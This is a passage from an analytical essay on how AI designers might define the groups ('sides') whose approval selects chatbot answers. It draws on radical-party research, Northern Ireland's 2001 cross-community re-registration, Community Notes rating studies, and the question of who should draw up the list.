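Estlund points out that nobody is reasonable all the time, so no one's objection should be decisive just because of who made it. The test is whether a reasonable person could make the objection, since an extremist can have a good complaint about hospital waiting times and a committed democrat can reject an answer out of spite.

Designers can therefore try to limit extremists' influence in three quite different ways. The table shows how each would affect a member of the movement against the ethnic minority.

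| What designers exclude | What happens to the member |
|---|---|
| The person | Nobody asks him to rate any answer, even one about hospitals. |
| The view | He rates answers like everyone else, but his movement is not a side. |
| The way of arguing | He counts among people who want less immigration. Answers give their case about wages and housing, but without insults or calls for violence. |

Excluding the person is the hardest to justify. It punishes him on questions where his extremism is irrelevant, and the designers would have to track people's political beliefs to do it. It is also closest to what Stray fears, since the people excluded would learn that nothing they think will count.

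If designers don't count an extremist's view as a side but still count his ratings, he keeps some influence. On immigration, his ratings affect the average of whichever side the designers put him on. If extremists made up a tenth of that side and all disapproved of an answer, they would lower the side's approval rate by at most ten points. That effect is modest, but if extremists had a side of their own, their ratings could determine which answer wins.

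Excluding a way of arguing fits Stray's exception best, because people can incite violence on behalf of almost any position. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders similarly barred participants from saying the 7 October attack was right but let them explain its causes. People can still make most demands under this kind of rule. For example, they can argue for halving immigration without insulting anyone.

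An extremist movement's main demand, that a minority lose its citizenship, denies that the minority's members are equals, however politely someone argues for it. The demand therefore fails a test that requires treating people as equals. A chatbot can still describe the movement accurately to a student who asks about it, including what its members want and why they joined. It doesn't need the members' approval to do this, just as it can explain the arguments for a flat Earth without letting flat-earthers choose the answer.

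Designers could also look at why people disapprove. Stray and colleagues collected 29,736 comments in which participants explained what they liked or disliked about each reply. They used language models to help identify 22 common reasons for disliking a reply, such as that it was one-sided or ignored the user's concerns. Designers could use such comments to count an extremist's complaint that an answer ignores housing shortages, while setting aside his complaint that it treats the minority as equals.

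This would follow Estlund's idea closely, but people can hide their real reasons, especially once they know which ones the designers will set aside. Whoever sorts the comments can also dismiss an inconvenient objection by calling it prejudice. Publishing a list of the excluded reasons, with examples, would at least let outsiders check how the designers applied it.

### What happens when radical parties win seats

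Stray is worried that excluding extremists will turn people against democracy, while others fear that recognizing them will make their views respectable. Political scientists have studied whether recognition has this effect by looking at what happens after radical parties enter parliament.

*Do Voters Polarize When Radical Parties Enter Parliament?* (Bischof and Wagner, 2019) begins with the Netherlands, where the radical-right Lijst Pim Fortuyn won its first seats in 2002. In a survey that interviewed the same voters before and after the election, voters across the political spectrum moved further from the centre. But the party's leader, Pim Fortuyn, had been murdered before the election, and some voters may have been reacting to that.

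The study then analysed surveys from 17 countries between 1973 and 2016 in two ways. One compared changes within each country while allowing for trends that all the countries shared. The other compared a country where a radical-right party had entered parliament with a weighted mixture of countries chosen to resemble it beforehand. Polarisation rose by about half a standard deviation after radical-right parties entered parliament, a substantial effect.

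Bischof and Wagner suggest that when a radical-right party enters parliament, its supporters feel freer to express views they already held, while its opponents take stronger positions against it. Over the longer term, the money and media attention that come with seats may also help the party change people's minds. Green parties had no comparable effect when they entered parliament, perhaps because they broke a weaker taboo.

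Valentim (2021) examined more directly whether people become willing to admit their support. He ran three studies:

1. He measured how far surveys understated the vote for radical-right parties, and compared parties just above the threshold for winning seats with parties just below it. Parties so close to the line should be similar in other ways, so a difference is probably due to the seats.
2. He compared how much people said they liked these parties in different kinds of interview, since people may hide an embarrassing opinion from some interviewers more than from others.
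3. He examined how far surveys understated the vote for the UK Independence Party before and after it entered parliament, using a comparison designed to separate the effect of entry from other changes over time.

The results supported his view that when a radical-right party enters parliament, its voters see their opinions as more legitimate and become more willing to reveal them.

Defenders of excluding extremists can cite this evidence to argue that a taboo restrains people and that official recognition weakens it. Stray can reply that the taboo only hid views people already held. Neither study tested whether parties that were kept out went on to attack democracy, so his main prediction remains open.

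The evidence also concerns parties entering parliament, not how other parties then treat them. In several European countries, mainstream parties have refused to govern with the radical right, an arrangement known as a cordon sanitaire. Bischof and Wagner think a party's election may make its supporters feel legitimised even if other parties still shun it, but they didn't test the effect of a cordon separately. They also suspect that entry matters most where others had treated the party as an outcast. If so, long exclusion could strengthen the effect of eventual recognition.

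Newer research covers feelings as well as opinions. In *When the Radical Right Enters Parliament*, Dalheimer proposes that a radical party's success might temporarily unite the voters who oppose it. Such a backlash could bring mainstream camps closer together while pushing them further from the radical party.

These findings apply only loosely to AI. Bischof and Wagner call a party extreme if it is further from the centre than its competitors, whether or not it opposes democracy, so many of the parties in their study might not be extremist in Rawls's sense. Election results are also widely publicized and show how many people support a party. A company's list of sides is a technical document that few users will read, and being on it doesn't give a movement money or seats.

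Users do see the answers, however. If a chatbot presents removing a minority's citizenship as one of three main positions on immigration, a reader may conclude that the idea has become respectable. One answer would probably have far less effect than an election, but a popular chatbot might repeat it millions of times. The effect should depend on how the answer describes the position, and designers could test this. They could show each participant, at random, an answer that treats the position as a normal option, one that reports it as a view rejecting equal citizenship, or one that leaves it out. They could then ask participants how acceptable they think other people find the position, and check whether any version makes its supporters trust the chatbot less.

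Valentim's findings also create a practical problem for designers who use surveys to identify sides. If people hide a stigmatised opinion, surveys will undercount the people who hold it. If the opinion becomes more respectable, more of them will admit to it, and the group could appear large enough to qualify as a side even though nobody has changed their mind.

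## How the list of sides can be rigged

Someone who can change the list of sides may be able to change the winning answer without persuading anyone. Politicians have long done something similar with electoral districts. Suppose nine voters live in three districts of three, and four of them support party B. If the map puts two of B's supporters in one district and two in another, B wins two of the three districts with a minority of the votes. If the map instead puts three of them in one district, B wins only that district.

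A list of sides is easier to rig than a map of electoral districts. Many countries require districts to have similar populations, and every voter lives in exactly one. Sides don't have to meet either condition, so a designer can give a side with 3% of the public the same power as one with 48%, or leave people off the list. The table shows four ways to rig the list and the effect of each under max-min approval.

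| Move | Effect on each answer's lowest approval rate | How someone could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a side | Lowers it or leaves it the same | To defeat an answer that part of a side dislikes |
| Merging two sides | Raises it or leaves it the same | To rescue an answer by hiding a small group's objection in a larger group |
| Adding a side | Lowers it or leaves it the same | To defeat an answer that the new side dislikes |
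| Dropping a side | Raises it or leaves it the same | To rescue an answer that only the dropped side dislikes |

A side's approval rate is an average of its parts' rates, so when a designer splits a side, at least one part must approve at the old rate or lower. When a designer merges two sides, the combined rate is at least as high as the lower of the two. Splitting sides or adding new ones can therefore never raise the score of an answer the designer likes, but it can lower a rival answer's score by more than it lowers the preferred answer's.

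Earlier examples showed three of the ways to rig the list. Merging the legalists into side 2 hid their objection to an answer about Gaza. Leaving a disparaged minority off the list let a prejudiced answer win, and adding an extremist side that disliked every answer gave that side control of the result.

### Listing a side twice

Suppose the left and the right are equally large and rate two answers, X and Y. X wins whether the designers average the two sides' approval rates or, as Polis does, multiply them. Now suppose the designers list the right twice, perhaps as "conservatives" and "Republicans", and both versions approve at the same rates.

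| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 50% |
| Right | 45% | 65% |
| Average of two sides | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Product of two sides | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Average with the right listed twice | 56.7% | 60% |
| Product with the right listed twice | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Lowest rate, with either list | 45% | 50% |

Listing the right twice makes Y win by both methods, because the right's opinion counts for two-thirds of the result. As in the earlier Polis example, max-min approval picks the same answer with either list.

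The designers could fix the average by weighting each side by its size. If they then split the right in half, each half would get half the weight, and X would still win. A size-weighted average is the share of all the people polled who approve, so dividing them differently doesn't change it. But weighting by size defeats the purpose of having sides, because a large majority can again overrule a small group.

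### Splitting a side that disagrees with itself

Adding an exact copy of a side doesn't change which answer wins under max-min approval, but splitting a side into parts that disagree can. Suppose an AI is choosing between two answers, X and Y, to the question of whether a country should admit more foreign workers. X has 65% approval on the left and 60% on the right, while Y has 55% on both. X wins because its lowest rate, 60%, is higher than Y's 55%.

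The right's 60% approval of X may be an average of two very different groups. Half of the right cares most about business, and 90% of that half approves of X. The other half cares most about national identity, and only 30% of that half approves. Both halves approve of Y at 55%. If the designers list the halves separately, X's lowest approval rate falls to 30%, and Y wins.

| List of sides | X's lowest rate | Y's lowest rate | Winner |
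|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 60% | 55% | X |
| Left, business right, identity right | 30% | 55% | Y |

This split may be fair. The identity half has a real objection, which the right's average concealed, and the two halves disagree about the subject of the question. Someone who made the split because they had noticed this disagreement would be correcting the list, but someone who wanted Y to win and tried different splits until X lost would be rigging it. Both could end up with the same three sides, so no one could tell from the ratings which of them drew up the list.

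The split also doesn't help the right as a whole, because its business half liked X much better than Y and now gets Y. Under max-min approval, a political movement therefore gains nothing by getting designers to list it twice, but a faction within it can gain a lot by getting itself listed separately.

Smaller sides also produce lower scores by chance. If 60% of each of ten groups approves of an answer and the designers poll 50 people from each group, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be around 49%. An answer may therefore win only because chance lowered its score less than it lowered the others.

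If every person is a side, an answer's lowest approval rate is 100% when everyone approves and 0% otherwise. A single objector therefore has a veto, as each of the Roman guardians did, and if every answer has an objector, they all tie at zero. If there is only one side, max-min approval selects the answer that the most people approve of. Designers can therefore move the outcome closer to majority rule or to unanimity by dividing the public into fewer or more sides.

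### Northern Ireland's temporary unionists

People can also rig a result by moving between sides while the list stays the same. Politicians in Northern Ireland did this in 2001. Members of its Assembly register as Nationalist, Unionist or Other. The Northern Ireland Act 1998, in *Part I Preliminary*, lets a proposal pass a cross-community vote in either of two ways:

- A majority of all members voting support it, including a majority of the nationalists and a majority of the unionists.
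- At least 60% of all members voting support it, along with at least 40% of the nationalists and 40% of the unionists.

A unionist's vote counts towards both the overall total and the unionist total, but the vote of a member registered as Other counts only towards the overall total. David Ford, then leader of the Alliance Party, which was neither unionist nor nationalist, called this rule "fundamentally sick and wrong" in a debate in the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001).

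The debate took place on 2 November, shortly after the Irish Republican Army (IRA) began to give up its weapons. David Trimble of the Ulster Unionist Party wanted to return as First Minister, with Mark Durkan of the nationalist SDLP as his deputy. Their election had to pass the stricter first test. The nationalists supported them, but many unionists, including Peter Weir and Pauline Armitage of Trimble's own party, objected to sharing power with Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA.

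The Women's Coalition had two members in the Northern Ireland Assembly, both registered as Other. They proposed letting members change their registration immediately. The existing rules required 30 days' notice, and a change then lasted for the life of the Assembly. The Assembly could alter these rules under the easier second test, and did so with the support of only 46% of unionists. Jane Morrice then re-registered as a unionist and Monica McWilliams as a nationalist.

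This wasn't enough, because when the Northern Ireland Assembly voted on Trimble and Durkan that day, 29 unionists supported them and 30 opposed them. All five Alliance members voted for the pair as Others, but their votes made no difference, because the pair had an overall majority of 67 to 30 without them.

Ford had said that morning that his party would not "dress up for Hallowe'en" by posing as unionists. The journalist Anne Cadwallader reported in the *Irish Echo* that the party changed its mind late on Saturday night in return for a promised review of the voting rules. On 6 November, the Northern Ireland Assembly passed a new rule that let members switch at once and switch back a week after giving notice. Ford and two colleagues, Eileen Bell and Seán Neeson, became unionists, and Trimble and Durkan won within the hour.

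| Vote | All members | Nationalists in favour | Unionists in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November, rule change | 65–30 | 37 of 37 | 26 of 56 (46.4%) | Passed |
| 2 November, election | 72–30 | 38 of 38 | 29 of 59 (49.2%) | Failed |
| 6 November, rule change | 70–29 | 38 of 38 | 28 of 57 (49.1%) | Passed |
| 6 November, election | 70–29 | 38 of 38 | 31 of 60 (51.7%) | Passed |

The same 99 people took part in the last two votes, and none changed their vote. Unionist support rose from 49.1% to 51.7% only because three supporters joined the unionists between the two votes.

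Peter Robinson of the Democratic Unionist Party, which opposed Trimble, argued that members should switch only if their identity had really changed. The rule was meant to stop either community from imposing a major decision on the other. Weir warned that 28 unionists could pose as nationalists and supply 40% of the nationalist vote. There were 42 nationalists, so 28 recruits would indeed have made up 40% of the enlarged group of 70. But unionists held only a little over half the seats, so they would still have needed help from Others to reach 60% overall.

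Morrice had a better defence than Ford's Alliance Party. The Women's Coalition drew its members and voters from all three categories, and it had first tried to register as all three at once. The Alliance members made no such claim. In its *Leaders Speech* the following year, the party admitted that it had had "to pretend to be something that we are not", but insisted that nothing else could have saved the peace agreement.

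The Alliance Party's complaint about the weight of its votes was fair, but it doesn't justify the switch. If Others had been a full third side with their own majority requirement, the unionists would still have blocked Trimble. The three members could change the result only by counting as unionists, which overrode most of the unionists whom voters had elected. Even Douglas Hogg, a member of the British parliament who welcomed the outcome, called the method a "sleight of hand" in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001).

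Robinson had proposed a safeguard under which most of a group's existing members would have to approve any newcomer. The Assembly rejected it by 70 votes to 29. The safeguard would have kept the Alliance members out, because 29 of the 57 unionists opposed Trimble. But it would also have let the larger faction in any group turn away sincere converts who might end its majority.

Robinson later challenged the election in court. In *Robinson v Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* (2002), the House of Lords upheld the election by three votes to two, according to 4ni's *Reid hits out at election challenge* (2002). The judges considered whether the Assembly could still hold a valid election after missing a six-week deadline, and did not rule on the switch itself.

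Parliament has since made the manoeuvre harder. Under the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Standing Orders* (2026), members may change their registration only when they join, leave or change parties. The votes of Others still count only towards the overall total, although Others grew from 8 of 108 members in 1998 to 18 of 90 in 2022. 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026) reports that the SDLP now wants the Assembly to rely less on these categories in the long run.

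An AI survey that asks people which side they belong to could have the same problem. In the example about foreign workers, suppose 1,000 people on the right rated the answers. If 91 opponents of X falsely said they were on the right, they would lower the right's approval of X from 60% to just under 55%, and Y would win. They would make up about 8% of the enlarged side. Designers could make such lying harder by using information people gave before they knew about the survey, such as their party registration.

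### Very active raters and vanishing notes

X's Community Notes software infers raters' positions from their ratings, so nobody can register for a side. But people can gain influence by rating a great many notes. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million raters and found that a fifth of the raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. The most active raters were also more sharply divided between the parties, judging by how they rated notes on Republicans' and Democrats' posts.

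The researchers then reran X's published algorithm without the ratings of its most active users. Removing just ten people disqualified 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that X would otherwise have shown to the public, or 3%. Removing 10,000 people, less than 1% of all raters, also changed which notes were rated unhelpful. Of the notes rated unhelpful before or after that removal, only 69% were rated unhelpful both times.

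These results show that a few raters have a lot of influence, but not that they were trying to manipulate anything. Someone who rates thousands of notes may be a conscientious volunteer. Removing the ten most active raters also removes a lot of information, which could push borderline notes below the threshold whatever the raters' politics. Researchers could test for this by deleting the same number of ratings at random and comparing the results. Nudo and colleagues suggest that X could limit how many ratings each person contributes or give very active raters less weight. Either change would reduce the influence of a single account, but not of someone who controls many.

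They also cite a simulation in which a small minority of bad actors could suppress reliable notes. This is closer to evidence of rigging, although the simulation used artificial ratings.

X keeps updating a note's score after publishing it, so a note can later disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that 13,202 of 43,782 published notes (30.2%) had lost their helpful status in data up to July 2024. Notes on posts about health and politics were more likely to disappear than other notes.

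Publishing a note seems to change who rates it and how. The number of ratings jumped by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author rated it more favourably, while those who usually disagreed rated it more harshly. Those who usually disagreed supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after publication. Yet when the researchers reran the algorithm without these raters' later ratings, the helpfulness scores of the notes that had disappeared rose more than those of any other notes.

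Chuai and colleagues conclude that biased or strategic rating probably explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does. They point out that ratings remained favourable overall and that the opposed raters turned against notes even when they cited high-quality sources. But favourable ratings overall don't show that a note should have stayed up, because Community Notes is supposed to reject notes that only one camp likes. A note might appear before many people on the other side have seen it and disappear once they have. Excluding the opposed raters is also much like dropping a side, and would tend to raise a note's score whether those raters were manipulating the system or sincerely objecting. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish individual bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

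An AI company that used a similar method would have to decide when to stop collecting ratings. If it stopped early, a few enthusiasts could determine the answer. If it let people keep rating an answer that users could already see, opponents could organise against that answer.

### Why protection against duplicate answers isn't enough

Social choice theorists have long studied a related way to rig elections by adding near-copies of a candidate. A voting method has independence of clones if adding a duplicate of one candidate doesn't change the result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) traces the idea to a 1987 article by Nicolaus Tideman and applies it to training language models.

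Developers often train a model by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer. An algorithm then scores every answer. The standard algorithm ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates. An answer's average win rate is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, A, B.

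| | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of C | 65% | 60% | A |
| Two copies of C | 63% | 70% | B |

A second copy of C helps B because B beats C by a wide margin, and the algorithm now counts that win twice. Nobody has changed their ranking of the original three answers. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is also vulnerable to near-copies, such as an answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym. Their own method gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and they prove that adding a near-copy doesn't change the method's scores much.

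The proof covers duplicate answers, but someone rigging a list of sides creates duplicate groups of people. Designers could adapt the idea by giving less weight to sides that rate answers alike. This would fix the average in the first example, because the two copies of the right would share one side's weight.

Max-min approval needs no such repair, since even near-copies of a side have little effect on it. If a designer splits a side into parts whose approval of each answer is within two points of the whole side's, no answer's lowest approval rate can fall by more than two points, so an answer that led by more than that still wins.

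None of this helps when the parts of a side really differ. The business and identity halves of the right aren't clones, since their approval of X differs by 60 points, and any rule that treated them as clones would ignore a real disagreement. Protection against clones stops people from gaining power by adding duplicate sides, but designers still have to decide which differences deserve separate sides.

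### Setting a minimum size

Designers could require each side to include a minimum share of the people polled. A 20% minimum would allow at most five separate sides and prevent anyone from creating a side for a handful of objectors. Designers could also make it harder to leave out a large, like-minded group by guaranteeing every such group a place on the list, as the clustering rule of Aziz and others does.

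A minimum size would still allow many splits. If the right is half of the public, its business and identity halves would each have 25% and qualify. A minimum would also help anyone who wanted to silence a group slightly above the limit. They could divide a group of 22% into two groups of 11%, both too small to count, and then merge each into a larger side.

A minimum size also excludes small groups that nobody is using to rig the list, such as the disparaged minority with 3% of the public. Konya and colleagues set no minimum in their Israeli and Palestinian dialogue, where they also grouped participants by traits such as age, gender and religiosity. Their second way of selecting statements made it less likely that one small subgroup would veto a statement by accident, but it also meant that a small group's real objection might not stop a statement.

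### Publishing the list before the ratings

A company could publish its list of sides and its reasons for including each one. Outsiders could then notice if a group was missing or appeared twice. If the company also published the ratings, outsiders could recalculate the winner. Both studies of Community Notes were possible because X releases its code and data.

Publicity doesn't always prevent rigging. The Northern Irish politicians changed sides in a public session, and their opponents explained before the vote what was happening. Openness let others contest the result in court and press for better rules, but Trimble was already in office by then.

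It also matters when the list of sides is published. In Northern Ireland, supporters of the election knew from the failed vote roughly how many more unionists they needed. AI designers who choose the sides after seeing the ratings have the same advantage, and they may misuse it without meaning to. Suppose 60% of 200 people on the right approve of an answer, and a designer splits them in half by something irrelevant, such as their birthdays. The two halves' approval rates will differ by at least ten percentage points about one time in five, just by chance. A designer who tries ten unrelated splits has nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one gap that large.

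Designers can avoid this by committing to the list before anyone rates the answers. Medical researchers similarly register in advance which groups of patients they will compare. But a survey may later reveal a disagreement that nobody expected and that the list leaves out. To include such disagreements, designers could use one group of people to find the sides and a fresh group to rate the answers. A division that appeared only by chance in the first group would probably make little difference in the second.

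The rule for changing the list should also be at least as hard to satisfy as the rule for choosing an answer. In Northern Ireland it was easier, because Trimble's supporters needed a majority of unionists to elect him but only 40% of them to change the rule about who could become a unionist. A company that can revise its list whenever it likes has an even weaker safeguard.

### Checking other plausible divisions

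Instead of relying on one list, designers can see whether the same answer wins with several. This table continues the example about foreign workers.

| How the designers divide people | X's lowest rate | Y's lowest rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 60% | 55% | X |
| Left and right, each divided by age | 57% | 54% | X |
| Four regions of the country | 58% | 53% | X |
| Left, business right, identity right | 30% | 55% | Y |

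X wins with three of the four lists, but counting lists would be a mistake. The last division matters most because it reflects a disagreement about foreign workers, while age and region make little difference here. Someone who wanted X to win could also use cloning on whole lists, by adding ten more irrelevant divisions and reporting that X had won 13 times out of 14.

Designers could instead judge each answer by its worst result across all the lists. This protects the identity half and selects Y, whose rate never falls below 53%. But every additional list gives more groups the power to block an answer. If designers tested every possible division, some divisions would make a single objector a whole side, which would give that person a veto.

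They therefore need to limit the test to plausible divisions. Papachristou and Kleinberg (2025) use a similar limit in *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks*, which studies how groups influence opinion in a social network when the platform doesn't know exactly who belongs to which group. Their method starts with the platform's best estimate of the groups and prepares for the worst case among groupings reasonably close to it. AI designers could similarly start with the best-supported list of sides and vary its uncertain parts, such as where the boundary between two sides falls or whether to merge two sides with similar views.

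If the same answer wins by a clear margin with every list, the exact list matters less, and nobody has much to gain by rigging it. If the winner changes, designers should publish the competing results and look for a better answer. In this case, they could add the identity half's main concerns to X and poll everyone again. A revised answer that won 58% approval from that half and kept at least 58% from every other side would beat Y with all four lists.

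## Who should draw up the list

A designer who tests an answer against several plausible lists of sides still has to decide which lists are plausible. Putting that decision to a public vote raises a similar problem, because someone must first choose the voters. Suppose a company holds a vote on whether the legalists should count as a side in the Gaza question. If someone disputes its choice of voters, the company needs another vote to settle the dispute, and it must choose voters for that one too.

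### A vote needs voters

Frederick Whelan made this regress central to the boundary problem in 1983. Arrhenius quotes his conclusion that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes about boundaries. Whelan hoped that admitting this would moderate the claim that only democratic decisions are legitimate. Robert Dahl agreed that democratic ideas give no definite answer about who the people are.

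With sides, the problem comes back even if everyone accepts the choice of voters. Suppose the two political camps each make up 45% of the voters and the legalists 10%, and only the legalists want to be counted as a side. A majority vote rejects them by 90 to 10. The company might think this unfair and require every side to agree to any change. But then the result depends on the list it starts with. If the list has only the two camps, they can keep the legalists off it, and if it has all three groups, the legalists can block their own removal.

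The referendum on the Good Friday Agreement shows how much can depend on which groups are listed. Arrhenius cites an estimate that 96% of Catholics in Northern Ireland supported the agreement but only 52% of Protestants did, so it had a majority in both communities. If Protestants who opposed power-sharing had counted as a separate community, it would have lacked a majority in one of the three, and we can't tell from the votes which way of counting was right.

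### Settling it by principle

Arrhenius thinks Whelan's conclusion is too gloomy. He argues that nobody should expect a voting method to determine who votes, because people adopt the method to serve some ideal, and that ideal can guide the choice of voters without a prior vote. A utilitarian who supports elections because they increase well-being should want whichever electorate increases it most. A follower of Rawls should want the one that best protects basic liberties, equal opportunity and the worst-off.

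A company can likewise ask why it wants cross-group approval. This stops the regress but doesn't end the dispute, because people also disagree about the reasons, and a list meant to show equal respect can differ from one meant to earn public trust.

Principles also help more in deciding whom to consult than in deciding how to group those people into sides. A company that had good reason to poll would-be immigrants might still not know whether to count the engineers and farm labourers among them as one side or two.

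### Starting with an existing body

A more practical answer is to let an existing body draw up the list and let the people it leaves out object. Some electorates have grown this way. Swiss men refused women the vote in national elections in 1959 and granted it in 1971. Women couldn't vote in either referendum, but they could campaign.

Objecting doesn't always get people a say. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, all of which lay within 40 kilometres of it. Swedes chose the site through their parliament. Arrhenius points out that the Danes, who would arguably have suffered most from a serious accident, had little influence beyond the chance to lobby.

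People can object to being left out only if they know about it. Jakob Finci could point to the rule that barred him from office in Bosnia and take his case to court. People who distrust health agencies may never learn that a survey has divided them between left and right, and they probably have no organisation to complain on their behalf. This reply therefore works better for recognised groups than for sides that exist only as a pattern in data.

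### Revising a provisional list

A company could also start with an imperfect list and keep correcting it, as Fung would have states do with their boundaries. An AI company can revise its list easily, but the corrections may not lead to the best list, or even to the same list each time.

In Lister's example, five parties are ordered from left to right, and each accepts only parties up to two places away. Suppose the list starts with party 3 alone, and a newcomer needs the consent of every party already on it.

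| Order in which parties apply | Final list |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 4, 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4, 5, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 5 |

The parties' opinions of one another are the same in every row, but the final list leans left, centre or right depending on who applied first. If one listed party's consent were enough, party 3 would let everybody in. The order of applications would then not matter, but a single side could bring in an extremist movement. Someone outside the list therefore has to choose the rule for revising it.

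### No neutral author

It would help if whoever draws up the list were neutral, but *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that anyone could be. A moderate view is a political position like any other, and saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side. It is also hard to check whether an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and other people's intentions are hidden. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, because it comes in degrees.

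The researchers also tested how several older models handled different kinds of questions. They thought a model should directly answer questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 69% of its answers, so the two companies' models differed in how often they treated these questions as settled. The researchers also had to decide which questions deserve more than one side, and they call their view of the right response subjective.

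If nobody who could draw up the list is neutral, it matters more that the people left out can appeal.

### Developers

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes an early version with a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", which asked ChatGPT to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources. Like Wikipedia's test, this puts groups that publish little at a disadvantage. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI added that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. A user could therefore discuss a view that ChatGPT's ordinary answers would leave out.

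OpenAI has revised the document several times since. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how models should respond to false or unsupported premises. On 29 October it reorganised the guidance around five values, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. People who accept all five values could still disagree about whether the legalists are a side.

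Anthropic's equivalent, a constitution for Claude published in January 2026, asks for balance mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. It says Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. This handles flat-Earth claims better than counting believers would, but it leaves Anthropic to decide who is reasonable and informed, which is the difficulty Estlund found in Rawls.

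OpenAI is uneasy about having this kind of power. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command and not choose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society. Otherwise, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But most people who ask about abortion don't say whose views to include. OpenAI's defaults then determine whose views are included, so the company can't avoid the responsibility by deferring to users.

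Developers have practical advantages, since they can apply one policy to millions of questions and correct a mistake quickly. Critics can also hold them to written rules. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised users of its consumer products transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour.

A group that a developer leaves out can complain, seek publicity or use another product, but it can't make the developer change the list. Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Belfer Center, 2022), which is about social media feeds, gives reasons not to rely on a company's goodwill. Platforms want profit and attention, and they have an incentive to protect politicians who can help them. According to an internal Facebook document he cites, the company's public policy team commonly vetoed launches that would hurt politically sensitive actors.

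### Governments

An elected government has a mandate that a company lacks. In July 2025, the White House issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. It didn't say which groups count as sides or ask anyone to measure their approval. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and make sure staff could report answers that violate them.

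A government may reasonably refuse to buy a slanted product, and the order let companies sell other models to everyone else. But its only example of dogma came from one side of American politics, and a later president could keep the wording and change the example. Ovadya argues that people who don't trust politicians in office to regulate money in politics shouldn't trust them to regulate attention either, because both can keep politicians in power.

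In a democracy, people who object to a government's list can vote against the government or go to court. But courts may be more useful to companies than to the groups left off it. Fisher and colleagues note that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', so an American law about what chatbots may say could be unconstitutional. An unlisted group has no similar right to appear in a chatbot's answers. Foreigners who use an American model can't vote against the US government.

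Fisher and colleagues see a more limited role for governments in promoting competition and transparency. A law could require companies to publish their lists and test alternatives, without letting ministers choose the sides.

### Citizens' assemblies

Ovadya and Thorburn would ideally leave decisions about bridging to the people affected. They suggest citizens' assemblies because billions of people can't deliberate together. In the Belfer Center report, Ovadya describes an assembly as a representative sample of the affected population that hears from experts and interested parties, deliberates, and then decides. South Korea has used this kind of process for nuclear policy and France for climate policy. Ovadya would like platforms, governments and civil society groups to convene assemblies together through neutral third parties. He accepts that an assembly might reject bridging altogether.

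Randomly chosen panel members have less to gain from a particular list than a company or a governing party does. Unlike respondents to a quick survey, they also have time to learn about a group they had never considered.

But the organisers still have to choose which population to sample, so the regress returns. If the question is which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, an assembly of Armenians and Azerbaijanis would probably draw up a different list from a world assembly. A random assembly can also miss small groups. If it has 100 people, there is about a 5% chance that it includes nobody from a minority that makes up 3% of the population, and a 37% chance that it includes nobody from a group that makes up 1%. Organisers can reserve seats for such groups, but they need a list of groups first.

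Ovadya and Thorburn want assemblies to decide how far bridging is appropriate for a system, which is a different question from who the sides are. The public consultations closest to this subject haven't handed over the choice of sides either:

- For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. They largely agreed with it. OpenAI changed some of its rules where they didn't, but the company decided which changes to make.
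- Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, went further and let the public help write a policy. An algorithm looked for points of agreement across divides, GPT-4 turned them into clauses, and experts and the public revised the draft before a final vote. Participants shaped the policy, but the researchers supplied the method for finding agreement.
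- In the Israeli and Palestinian dialogue, representatives of each side reviewed the questions and results, but the organisers had already chosen the three sides.

Participants in a Polis conversation come closest to drawing up the list themselves, because they write the statements that the software uses to group them. But nobody asks them whether the groups are right.

An assembly could decide how developers should choose sides, since it couldn't draw up a separate list for every question people ask a chatbot. It could decide, for instance, whether a group of 3% qualifies when an answer is about its members, and then try the rule on a few hard cases. It should do both before anyone has rated the answers. Most assemblies disband when they finish, so later objectors have nobody to appeal to. A permanent body with rotating members could hear complaints from unlisted groups, provided the company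 had agreed in advance to follow its rulings.

### Choosing among partisan systems

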